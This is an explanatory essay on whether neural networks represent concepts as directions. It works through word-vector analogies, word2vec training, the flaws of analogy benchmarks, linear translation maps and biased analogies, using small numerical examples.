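# Word-vector arithmetic and latent-space interpolation as evidence that neural networks represent concepts as directions

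## What it means to encode a concept as a direction

Neural networks compute with lists of numbers. A language model converts each word of its input into such a list, and an image generator turns a list into a picture. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a property, such as the gender of a noun or a smile on a face, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the hypothesis is appealing because, if it is true, people can find out what information a network holds, or change what it produces, using addition, subtraction and weighted sums.

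The word "linear" covers several different claims in this literature, however, and a network can satisfy one of them and fail another.

### Vectors, offsets and angles

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A vector with two entries can be drawn as a point on graph paper, or as the arrow from the origin to that point. The vectors inside neural networks usually have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

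Researchers name a vector after the place where it occurs. An embedding is a vector that a network has learned for one item, usually a word, and it stays the same wherever the word appears. An activation is the vector that one layer of a network produces for a particular input, so the same word can have different activations in different sentences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example "not too bad actually", where a fixed embedding of "bad" misleads because the sentiment depends on the words around it. A latent space contains the vectors that a generator turns into images, text or sound. A feature is a property of the input that a network is thought to represent in its embeddings, activations or latent space.

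Suppose a tiny network has learned these embeddings: man = (1, 1), woman = (3, 2), king = (0, 3) and queen = (2, 4). Subtracting man from woman gives the offset (2, 1), and so does subtracting king from queen, so the same step leads from the male word to the female word in both pairs. Similarly, king − man and queen − woman both equal (−1, 2), an offset for royalty. The four points are the corners of a parallelogram, and king − man + woman equals (2, 4), which is queen.

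An offset's direction is the way it points, regardless of its length. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) have the same direction, and (−2, −1) points the opposite way. Both coordinates change between man and woman here, so neither axis of the graph paper is "the gender axis". A single neuron, meaning one entry of an activation, corresponds to a direction that runs along an axis. The hypothesis allows a concept to be encoded in a single neuron but does not require it.

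Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions agree. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The two gender offsets above have cosine 1. The gender offset and the royalty offset have cosine 0, because their dot product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0.

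### Three claims under one name

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims, each of which identifies a feature with a different mathematical object. Three of these claims matter most for the evidence from word vectors and image generators.

One is the claim of a constant offset. If a and b are counterparts that differ only in the feature, then

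h_b − h_a ≈ v

where h_a and h_b are their vectors and v is the same for every such pair. Man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress should all differ by roughly one vector.

Another is the claim of a linear readout. Some fixed set of weights w and a constant c turn any vector h into a score for the feature:

score = w · h + c

In the example, twice the first coordinate plus the second is 3 for man and king and 8 for woman and queen. Subtracting 3 and then dividing by 5 gives a score of 0 for the male words and 1 for the female ones. Researchers call a weighted sum like this a linear probe when they fit its weights to a network's activations.

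The most ambitious of the three is the claim of additive composition, on which the whole vector is a sum of feature directions:

h = h₀ + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Each W is the direction of one feature, each x is the strength of that feature in the input, and h₀ is a fixed starting point. Queen is then (1, 1) + 1 × (2, 1) + 1 × (−1, 2). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the idea by two properties: features combine by addition, and a feature grows more intense as its vector grows longer. This is a strong claim about a network. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that just a collection of features is a much poorer data structure than most computer programs use. For instance, the sum of "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" is the same vector whether the red shape is the square or the circle, so a network that tracks which shape has which color needs more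 than a plain sum.

All three claims hold at once for the four words above, which makes it easy to run them together. It takes only a small change to pull them apart. Keep man where it was and move the other three words:

| | First layout | Second layout |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| woman | (3, 2) | (3, 3) |
| king | (0, 3) | (1, 6) |
| queen | (2, 4) | (3, 4) |
| woman − man | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
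| queen − king | (2, 1) | (2, −2) |
| cosine of the two offsets | 1 | 0 |

In the second layout, gender can be read perfectly from the first coordinate, which is 1 for both male words and 3 for both female words. But there is no constant offset between male and female words, because the step from man to woman is perpendicular to the step from king to queen. King − man + woman gives (3, 8), which is nearer to king than to queen.

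Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give the general formula behind this. Let s be +1 or −1 for the feature of interest (female or male) and c be +1 or −1 for the context (royal or common). Any arrangement of the four points has the form

r(s, c) = r₀ + s r_S + c r_C + sc r_SC

and the offset for the feature in context c is therefore 2r_S + 2c r_SC. The vector r_S is the part of the gender step that stays the same everywhere, and r_SC is a correction that changes sign with the context. In the second layout r_S is (1, 0) and r_SC is (0, −1). When these two parts are perpendicular, as they are here, the cosine between the two offsets is

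(‖r_S‖² − ‖r_SC‖²) / (‖r_S‖² + ‖r_SC‖²)

With equal lengths that is 0, and with a longer correction it would be negative. The readout along the first coordinate would be unaffected, so perfect readability does not limit how much the offsets can disagree.

The disagreement still matters in practice. A probe built from only the common words, with woman − man, (2, 2), as its weights, separates man from woman but gives king and queen the same score, 14. Yang and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, when a probe is carried over to a new context in this way, its error falls as the cosine rises. They also found intermediate values in a convolutional network trained on pictures of simple solid shapes, where the cosine went up and down during training and levelled off well below 1.

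Conversely, a constant offset between paired words does not imply that a cut-off can separate the two groups. If man, woman, king and queen lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the offset from the male word to the female word is +1 in both pairs, but no single cut-off separates the male words, at 0 and 2, from the female words, at 1 and 3.

Additive composition guarantees a constant offset between pairs that differ in one feature by the same amount, because everything else in the sum cancels in the subtraction. It does not guarantee that a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates can detect each feature. For example, if three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one is ever present, the vector is enough to identify which one. But a weighted sum that returns 0 for the first two must also return 0 for the third, so no such sum detects the third feature alone. Garg, Kleinberg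 and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many neurons a layer needs if it stores m features as a sum and at most k of them are present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number on the order of k log(m/k) is enough. If every feature must be recoverable by a weighted sum, the number has to grow nearly with the square of k. Either way, the layer can hold far more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

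Saying that a direction encodes a concept also requires choosing how accurate the readout must be. Quigley (2026), in *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*, tested word2vec and GloVe, two widely used sets of word embeddings, on yes-or-no properties of words. For most properties, some weighted sum of a vector's entries separated the positive cases from the negative ones at a cut-off. No property had a weighted sum that returned exactly 1 for every positive case and 0 for every negative one. This is roughly what one would expect, because an exact readout has to satisfy one equation per word but has only as many weights as the vector has entries, plus a constant. The shortfall can be modest, though. When Quigley constrained the vectors to permit exact readout, they kept 98 to 99 percent of their original variance on one set of words and 80 to 83 percent on another.

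The cosine between two offsets can also mislead, because it depends partly on the coordinates used to measure it. If we double the second coordinate of every vector in the first layout, and the next stage of the network halves that coordinate before using it, the network's output doesn't change. The gender offset becomes (2, 2), while the weights that read gender out become (2, ½), so an offset and a set of readout weights are different objects even when they happen to coincide, as they did in the original numbers. The two gender offsets are still exactly parallel, but the cosine between gender and royalty has moved from 0 to about 0.51. Park and colleagues show that language models have this freedom at their output. The predicted probabilities depend only on the product of a context vector and a word vector, so any invertible change to one can be undone in the other, and training does not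 favor one set of angles. They propose choosing a measure of angle that makes concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, perpendicular.

Park and colleagues also distinguish a claim about intervention, that adding a suitable vector to an activation changes one concept in the output and leaves the others unchanged. This claim uses the constant offset, but it depends on more than the positions of the points, because the later layers must also respond to the addition in the right way. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports language-model tasks in which such additions work even though the model's own output layer cannot decode the task from the activation.

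### A linear layout is not a linear function

These claims do not imply that the network as a whole computes a linear function. A linear function obeys f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and a stack of linear layers, however deep, is equivalent to a single matrix. Yang and colleagues study such networks because they can solve the equations exactly. Deep networks in practical use have non-linear steps between the linear ones. The layers of a transformer, the design behind most language models, contain attention, non-linear activation functions and normalisation, as Braun describes.

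The hypothesis is about how information is laid out between those steps. For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and one neuron that computes z = max(0, x + y − 1). The neuron's value is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, which no linear function of x and y can achieve. This non-linear step gives "exactly one input is on" a linear readout, x + y − 2z, although no weighted sum of x and y alone could separate those cases from the rest.

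Networks may arrive at such layouts because they make features easy for later layers to use. A typical layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a non-linearity, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature has a linear readout. Otherwise, the network needs extra layers to extract it. Garg and colleagues quote this argument from Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition, but object that it treats additive composition and readability as equivalent, when their own results show a gap between the two. The argument supports readability more directly than it supports the other two claims.

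### The weak and strong forms

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features that networks use are represented as directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, and warned that many successes for the weak form are not much evidence for the strong one. Researchers search with tools that find directions, so they could miss features represented in other ways. The difference matters for safety work, because a plan to list every feature of a model and check each one for danger makes little sense if many features are not directions.

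The strong form of the hypothesis can at least be proved wrong. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and small recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric shells. How strongly these count against the hypothesis depends on the definition of "linear". A circle needs two dimensions, so it refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction, but Anthropic would still count it as linear if it combines with other features by addition and scales with intensity. The shells are stronger evidence against the hypothesis, because a longer vector there represents a different position rather than more of the same feature.

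The weak form has the opposite problem, because one good example makes it true no matter how many failures are found. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is testable only when it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. On this view, extending evidence about gender in word embeddings to honesty in the middle layers of a language model takes a separate argument.

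The early evidence came from word embeddings and image generators. Researchers found that they could solve analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" by adding and subtracting word vectors. They also found that points along a straight line between two vectors in an image generator's latent space often gave plausible intermediate pictures, and that adding one fixed vector could put a smile on a face.

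## Solving word analogies by adding and subtracting vectors

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, were the first to report that king − man + woman gives a vector close to queen. They took their word vectors from a recurrent language model, a network that reads text one word at a time and predicts the next word from a running summary of the text so far. The summary is a vector s, which the network updates at each step:

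s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

The vector w(t) has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current word and 0 for every other word. The function f maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the matrix U by w(t) selects one column of U, which is the current word's embedding. Training adjusts the matrices so that the network assigns a higher probability to the next word in the text, and the network is given no information about grammar, meaning or analogies.

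Mikolov tells the story in TU Delft's interview *Uncovering the pioneering journey of Word2vec and the state of AI science*. He was an intern at Microsoft Research at the time, and his supervisor, Zweig, thought adding and subtracting word vectors was a silly idea. Mikolov had already checked the result and showed him *queen* on the screen. The two then tried verb tenses and plurals, with mixed success, though they did far better than random guessing.

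The geometric idea was forty years old by 2013. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, represented concepts such as animals as points in a space, and proposed that A is to B as C is to D when the vector from A to B equals the vector from C to D. In their model, people are more likely to choose an answer the closer it lies to the ideal fourth point. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, add that researchers had also solved analogies with vectors of word counts before 2013. The surprise was that a network trained only to predict text had learned a similar geometry.

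### The offset method

To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the method goes as follows:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Compute y = b − a + c.
3. Remove a, b and c from the possible answers.
4. Return the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with y.

The first paper does not mention step 3, but Mikolov says in the TU Delft interview that without this step the search would often return the word it started from.

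Real vectors never form an exact parallelogram. Suppose a network has learned the two-dimensional vectors in the second column below. Scaling them gives the third column, and then

y = woman − man + king = (0.8, 0.6) − (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 1.4)

| Word | Learned vector | Scaled to length 1 | Cosine with y |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.27 |
| woman | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |
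| king | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.93 |
| queen | (−1.4, 4.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.85 |
| castle | (−4, 3) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 |

King has the highest cosine, but step 3 has removed it, so the method returns queen, which has the highest cosine of the remaining words. This works even though the two gender offsets are far from parallel. Woman − man is (−0.2, 0.6) and queen − king is (−0.88, 0.16), and the cosine between them is only about 0.48.

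There is another way to write step 4. Every candidate x has length 1 and y is the same for all of them, so ranking the candidates by their cosine with y is equivalent to ranking them by

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

The score for queen is 0.35 + 0.28 + 0.60 = 1.23, and for castle it is −0.28 + 0.80 + 0 = 0.52. The method therefore searches for a word that resembles woman and king but not man. Church (2016) credits Levy and Goldberg with this reformulation in *Word2Vec*.

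Church also tested the king analogy on a widely used set of vectors trained on Google News. Queen came first with a cosine of 0.71, followed by monarch at 0.62 and princess at 0.59. The top ten also included crown prince, prince, kings and sultan. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the equation holds only roughly. The result is still strong, because two unrelated directions in a 300-dimensional space usually have a cosine near 0.

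### Results with the recurrent network

Mikolov and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 questions about English grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" To create the questions, they took 100 of the most frequent words in each of four categories from newspaper text and paired each word at random with five others from its category. The questions covered comparatives and superlatives, plurals, possessives and verb forms.

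For comparison, they used latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older technique that compresses a large table of word counts into short vectors. They trained both methods on the same 320 million words of broadcast news. The best LSA vectors, with 320 dimensions, gave correct answers to 16.5 percent of the questions. Recurrent-network vectors of the same size gave 28.5 percent, and a 1,600-dimensional combination of several networks gave 39.6 percent. Random guessing would be right a small fraction of one percent of the time. The combination did much better on verbs (62.2 percent) than on nouns (29.2 percent) or adjectives (23.9 percent).

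Some of the gap came from the number of dimensions. With 80 dimensions, the recurrent network scored 16.2 percent and LSA scored 12.8 percent. The network kept improving as dimensions were added, but LSA got worse between 320 and 640. Not every neural network produced such vectors. On a shortened version of the test, embeddings from Collobert and Weston's network scored at most 5 percent, compared with 19 percent for the 80-dimensional recurrent vectors, although the Collobert and Weston vectors were trained on much less text.

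A second experiment tested meaning rather than grammar. It used SemEval-2012 Task 2, a public competition that supplied word pairs for 79 relations, 69 of them for testing. The task was to rank pairs by how well they exemplify a relation, such as how well dish:bowl exemplifies the relation between a collection and its member, given clothing:shirt as a typical case. Because the fourth word is known, Mikolov and colleagues scored each pair by the cosine between b − a + c and that word's vector, averaged over the typical pairs. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.275 with the correct ones, against 0.230 for the best earlier system, which was built for the task, while their vectors were not tuned for it. Perfect agreement would be a correlation of 1, so most of the structure of these relations was still missing.

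### How word2vec learns its vectors

Mikolov moved to Google and built a faster method, word2vec. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) state that they wanted to maximize the accuracy of the vector arithmetic by designing models that preserve linear regularities among words. Word2vec's success on analogies is therefore weaker evidence about what networks do by themselves than the success of the recurrent network, whose analogies were a by-product of language modeling.

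Removing the non-linear hidden layer reduced computation the most, since that layer accounted for most of the computation in earlier networks. Mikolov told TU Delft that colleagues at Google were training whole language models to get word vectors, so they used nearly all of their computing time to train parameters they would throw away.

One of the two word2vec models, skip-gram, takes each word in a text and predicts the words around it. It gives every word w two vectors: v_w for when w is the center word, and u_w for when w is a neighbor. The probability of finding the word c near w is

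p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_j exp(u_j · v_w)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This formula, the softmax, turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A larger dot product between the center vector and the neighbor vector means a higher probability. Training maximizes the average log probability of the real neighbors over a text of T words:

(1/T) Σ_t Σ_j log p(w_{t+j} | w_t)

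with j running over the positions in a window on either side of position t.

The trouble is the denominator, which can have millions of terms. One remedy, the hierarchical softmax, arranges the vocabulary as a binary tree, so that the model computes a word's probability from a short series of left-or-right choices. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a simpler one, negative sampling. It replaces the prediction of a word with a yes-or-no question: did this pair of words come from the text, or did somebody make it up? For each real pair (w, c), the method draws k random "noise" words n₁, …, n_k and maximizes

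log σ(u_c · v_w) + Σ_i log σ(−u_{n_i} · v_w)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a score into a probability. The first term rewards a large dot product for the real pair, and the others reward small or negative dot products for the fake pairs.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate a training step with the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam, a". With apricot as the center word, jam is a real neighbor, and the noise words might be matrix and Tolstoy. The update to apricot's vector, with a small step size η, is

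v ← v + η [(1 − σ(u_jam · v)) u_jam − σ(u_matrix · v) u_matrix − σ(u_Tolstoy · v) u_Tolstoy]

This moves apricot toward jam and away from the other two. Each push is proportional to the model's error. If all three dot products are 0, the model gives every pair a probability of one half, and each push has half its maximum strength. Once the model gives apricot and jam a probability near 1, that pair hardly moves the vector. Over billions of steps, words with similar neighbors end up with similar vectors. The user then keeps the center vectors as the embeddings, or sometimes adds each word's center and context vectors together.

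Two adjustments for word frequency matter in practice. The method draws noise words with probability proportional to each word's frequency raised to the power 0.75, which gives rare words a somewhat larger share than their frequency alone would. It also skips frequent words at random, because a word like "the" reveals little about its neighbors. The probability of skipping a word that makes up a fraction f of the text is 1 − √(t/f). With the usual t of 0.00001, the method skips about 97 percent of the occurrences of a word that makes up one percent of the text. In a test by Mikolov and colleagues, skipping cut the training time of a hierarchical-softmax model from 41 minutes to 21 and raised its analogy accuracy from 47 to 55 percent. With negative sampling, skipping also shortened training but barely changed the accuracy.

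The other word2vec model, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), averages the vectors of the surrounding words, four on each side in the best version, and predicts the word in the middle. Averaging discards the order of the words.

### Results with word2vec

For word2vec, Mikolov and colleagues wrote a larger test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. The semantic questions cover capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female words such as brother and sister. The syntactic questions cover nine kinds of change in word form. The researchers listed word pairs by hand and then combined the pairs into questions, so 68 cities with their states gave about 2,500 questions. Only an exact match counted as correct, so a synonym of the right answer was marked wrong.

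They compared four architectures, each trained on the same 320 million words used for the recurrent network and each producing 640-dimensional vectors. The feedforward network predicts a word from the eight words before it and, like the recurrent network, has a non-linear hidden layer. The last column shows scores on the earlier grammar test.

| Architecture | Semantic (%) | Syntactic (%) | Earlier test (%) |
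|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 | 35 |
| Feedforward network | 23 | 53 | 47 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 | 56 |

The recurrent network, where the arithmetic first appeared, came last on every measure and correctly answered fewer than one in ten of the semantic questions. Mikolov and colleagues thought it did worse than the feedforward network because its word vectors feed directly into a non-linear layer. Skip-gram scored more than twice as high as CBOW on the semantic questions. Neither model has a hidden layer, so that cannot explain skip-gram's lead, and the prediction task must matter too.

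Accuracy improved most when both the amount of training text and the number of dimensions increased. In a test of CBOW with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, increasing the text from 24 million to 783 million words raised accuracy from 13.4 to 23.2 percent with 50-dimensional vectors, and from 24.0 to 50.4 percent with 600-dimensional vectors. The largest skip-gram model, with 1,000 dimensions and 6 billion words of training text, reached 65.6 percent overall and did about equally well on semantic and syntactic questions. Training it took two and a half days on 125 processor cores.

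Accuracy rose by about another 10 percentage points when Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using just one. Averaging presumably cancels some of the differences peculiar to each pair, which would make any single offset, such as woman − man, a noisy estimate of the shared direction.

Some relations were much easier than others. When Church ran the same test on the Google News vectors, accuracy was 91 percent for comparatives and 90 percent for plurals, but 35 percent for currencies and 29 percent for turning adjectives into adverbs. Wrong answers were often close to correct. Given Japan and sushi, one of the skip-gram models returned bratwurst for Germany and pizza for the United States but, incorrectly, tapas for France.

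Arithmetic also worked on names of more than one word. The Boston Globe is a newspaper and has little to do with globes, so Mikolov and colleagues searched the text for phrases whose words occur together unusually often and gave each phrase its own vector. They wrote 3,218 questions such as "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?", where the answer is another hockey team, the Toronto Maple Leafs. The best model trained on a billion words answered 47 percent correctly. A larger model, with 1,000 dimensions, reached 66 percent after training on 6 billion words and 72 percent after about 33 billion.

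### Adding two words together

Adding word vectors without subtracting any can also give sensible results. Mikolov and colleagues found that the nearest vector to Czech + currency was koruna, and the nearest to Vietnam + capital was Hanoi. For Russian + river, the second-nearest was Volga River. They called this additive compositionality. This differs from the claim that each word's vector is itself a sum of feature directions, because the vectors being added here represent whole words.

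Their explanation comes from the softmax. Since p(c | w) is proportional to exp(u_c · v_w), and the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials,

exp(u_c · (v_a + v_b)) = exp(u_c · v_a) × exp(u_c · v_b)

which is proportional to p(c | a) × p(c | b). The sum of two word vectors therefore predicts the product of their context distributions. A product of probabilities works like the word "and", because it is large only when both factors are reasonably large.

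Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three words occur as neighbors. Near "Russian", the probabilities are 0.6 for Kremlin, 0.1 for water and 0.3 for Astrakhan, a city on the Volga. Near "river", they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Multiplying the two probabilities for each neighbor gives 0.06, 0.06 and 0.09, or about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43 after rescaling. Astrakhan is now the most likely neighbor, although it was not the most likely neighbor of either word alone. A phrase that often occurs near Astrakhan, such as Volga River, would have a similar pattern of neighbors and so a similar vector.

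This argument has two gaps. The identity is exact for the softmax, but the models in these experiments used substitutes that need less computation, and for these it is only approximate. Also, the sum will be close to Volga River only if the phrase's real contexts resemble the product, which the formula does not guarantee. The nearest vector to Russian + river was Moscow, which is not a sensible combination of the two.

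*The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) offers another account, derived from assumptions about word frequencies, including Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare. It splits the vector of each word in a two-word phrase into a part for the contexts that both words share and a part for the contexts that they don't. The unshared parts are nearly independent of each other, so they tend to cancel when the vectors are added, while the shared parts reinforce each other. Addition should therefore work best when a phrase occurs mainly in contexts that both of its words share, and poorly for a phrase like "Boston Globe". Addition also cannot distinguish a phrase from the same words in reverse order.

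### Translating words with a matrix

Linear structure also appeared between languages. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English and Spanish text, and noticed that the numbers from one to five formed similar patterns in both spaces after a rotation. They then looked for a single matrix W that would carry any English vector x to the vector z of its Spanish translation, by minimizing

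Σ_i ‖W x_i − z_i‖²

over the 5,000 most frequent English words, with translations from Google Translate. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and took the nearest Spanish word.

On the next 1,000 words, the matrix's first answer was right 33 percent of the time, and the correct word was among its top five answers 51 percent of the time. Choosing the Spanish word with the most similar spelling was right 13 percent of the time, and the first answer from a method based on word counts was right 19 percent of the time. With corpora of several billion words, the matrix's accuracy rose to 53 percent for the first answer and 75 percent for the top five. For English to Czech, a more distant pair, the figures were 27 and 47 percent with the smaller corpora. For English to Vietnamese, they were only 10 and 30 percent even with billions of words, which the researchers attributed partly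 to the many synonyms in their Vietnamese vocabulary.

Translating word vectors with a matrix W preserves analogies because W(b − a) = Wb − Wa, so two English word pairs with the same offset still have the same offset after W maps them into the Spanish space. *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2020) examines this link between preserved analogies and linear maps. But a successful translation does not show that either language has parallel offsets, because a matrix can also map an irregular arrangement of points to a matching irregular arrangement. The translation results are therefore evidence that different languages produce similar layouts, but only indirect evidence that those layouts encode concepts as directions.

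The similarity is approximate, too. If one matrix were correct everywhere, fitting a separate matrix to each neighborhood of the space would give the same matrix each time. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) reports that these local matrices differ, and differ more the farther apart the neighborhoods are. Researchers have since built non-linear maps that translate more accurately in many settings, although *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings* cites cases, such as Portuguese and English, where a linear map still seems to do better.

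## What word analogy scores do and do not measure

A correct answer to a word analogy is evidence, but not proof, that two offsets are parallel, because the offset method can return the right word even when the offsets point in very different directions.

### How a nearby word can win

When all word vectors have length 1, the offset method answers "a is to b as c is to what?" with the candidate d that has the highest score:

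d · (b − a + c) = cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, found this form much less puzzling than the vector arithmetic. This form also shows that a word can score well just by being very close to c.

Here is an example with invented vectors. The question is "banana is to bananas as car is to what?"

| Candidate | Vector | Cosine with bananas | Cosine with banana | Cosine with car | Score |
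|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| banana | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| cars | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| bananas | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| road | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

If the three input words are allowed as answers, the method returns car. If we exclude them, as researchers normally do, it returns cars, which is correct. Yet the offset from banana to bananas is (0.2, −0.2), the offset from car to cars is (−0.28, −0.04), and the cosine between them is −0.6. Both offsets are short, so adding the first to car gives a point that is still near car, and cars is the closest remaining word.

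Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two influences by splitting the score of the correct answer into three terms:

d · (b − a + c) = c · d + (b − a) · (d − c) + (b − a) · c

The first term measures how close the answer is to c. The second measures how well the two offsets agree, and the third is the same for every candidate. For cars, the terms are 0.96, −0.05 and −0.20. Fournier and colleagues computed them for the Google News vectors on 40 kinds of relation. The agreement between offsets was positive on average for every relation, but it was almost always smaller than the closeness term.

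They also worked out when the correct answer will outrank c itself. For vectors of length 1, this happens only if

(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − cos(c, d)

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of d − c. So if the two offsets are equally long, the angle between them has to be less than 60 degrees, whatever that length is. In real embeddings the angles are too wide, which is why the method tends to return an input word. Several critics blamed short offsets instead, but Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves.

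### Scores without the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested how much of the published accuracy comes from closeness alone by replacing the offset method with methods that ignore or reverse the offset. One ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbor of c. Another ignores only a and returns the word nearest to b + c. A third subtracts the offset from c instead of adding it.

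Linzen tested these methods on the Google test, a set of 19,544 questions that Mikolov and colleagues wrote for word2vec, using skip-gram vectors with a window of five words on each side. The offset method scored 60 percent overall, compared with 31 percent for ignoring *a* and 24 percent for returning the nearest neighbor of *c*, so the offset helped considerably on average. For plurals, however, the nearest neighbor of the singular was correct 70 percent of the time, and even applying the offset in the opposite direction was correct 45 percent of the time. High accuracy on plurals is therefore mostly evidence that "car" and "cars" occur in similar contexts. The shortcuts did poorly on superlatives, such as "bad" and "worst", so success there is better evidence for a consistent offset.

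Vectors can score higher on analogies yet give weaker evidence that concepts are directions. Vectors trained with a two-word window had the lowest accuracy of the three sets that Linzen compared, at 53 percent, but they beat the nearest-neighbor shortcut by 42 points. Vectors trained with a ten-word window scored 58 percent but beat the shortcut by 33 points.

Linzen also reversed each question, for example by asking for the singular given the plural. If offsets are consistent, this should make no difference, because reversing the question only means subtracting the offset instead of adding it. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and the changes across categories closely followed the changes in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbor shortcut. Accuracy on common capitals fell from 90 to 53 percent. The largest fall, from 69 to 17 percent, was on American cities and their states, partly because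 a question like "Which city is in Illinois?" has many good answers and the test accepts only one.

The simplest check is to let the method return any word, including the three in the question. When Linzen did this, it returned c in 93 percent of cases and b in another 5 percent. Others found the same with different embeddings. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, reported that the accuracy of 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on the Google test fell from 72 to 19 percent under this check. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, ran it on a broader set of relations and found that the method returned the right answer about as rarely as it returned a, the word it is supposed to move away from.

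Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers is reasonable if the aim is to get good answers, since a person solving an analogy usually wouldn't repeat one. But it makes the score a less reliable measure of geometry, because the exclusion supplies information that the vectors did not. It can also lower scores unfairly. Rogers and colleagues point out that the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the method is not allowed to give.

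Schluter's more fundamental objection is that rewarding a network for giving similar vectors to words with similar contexts does not by itself create parallel offsets. Suppose the words for nationals (Dane, Frenchman, Spaniard) form one cluster and the languages (Danish, French, Spanish) form another. Swapping the vectors of Dane and Frenchman would leave both clusters unchanged, but the offsets from person to language would no longer match. Schluter infers that analogies arise more or less by chance. I think that goes too far, because word2vec is also trained to predict which particular words occur near "Dane", and the swap would make those predictions worse. But the argument does show that tight clusters of related words are not evidence for constant offsets.

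Papers often project word vectors onto a two-dimensional plot and draw a line between the words in each pair. Schluter notes that if the plot contains only two well-separated groups, these lines will look roughly parallel even if the offsets between the original vectors are not.

### How the exclusion of input words produced biased analogies

Two of the best-known findings about word embeddings are the analogies "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The second appears in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), in which crowd workers judged which computed analogies were stereotypes.

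Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual code could not have returned "doctor" for "doctor − man + woman", because it excludes the query's own words from the possible answers. When they removed this restriction on the Google News vectors, the query returned "doctor", and the query about the computer programmer returned "computer programmer". With the restriction, the first query returned "gynecologist", or "nurse" when "he" and "she" replaced "man" and "woman".

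The unrestricted answers don't show that the embeddings are unbiased. Without the restriction, accuracy on the Google test fell from 74 to 21 percent, mostly because the method repeated an input word, so it would probably have returned "doctor" from a biased embedding too. Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies to measure bias, but they agree that embeddings encode human biases and cite other measurements that show it.

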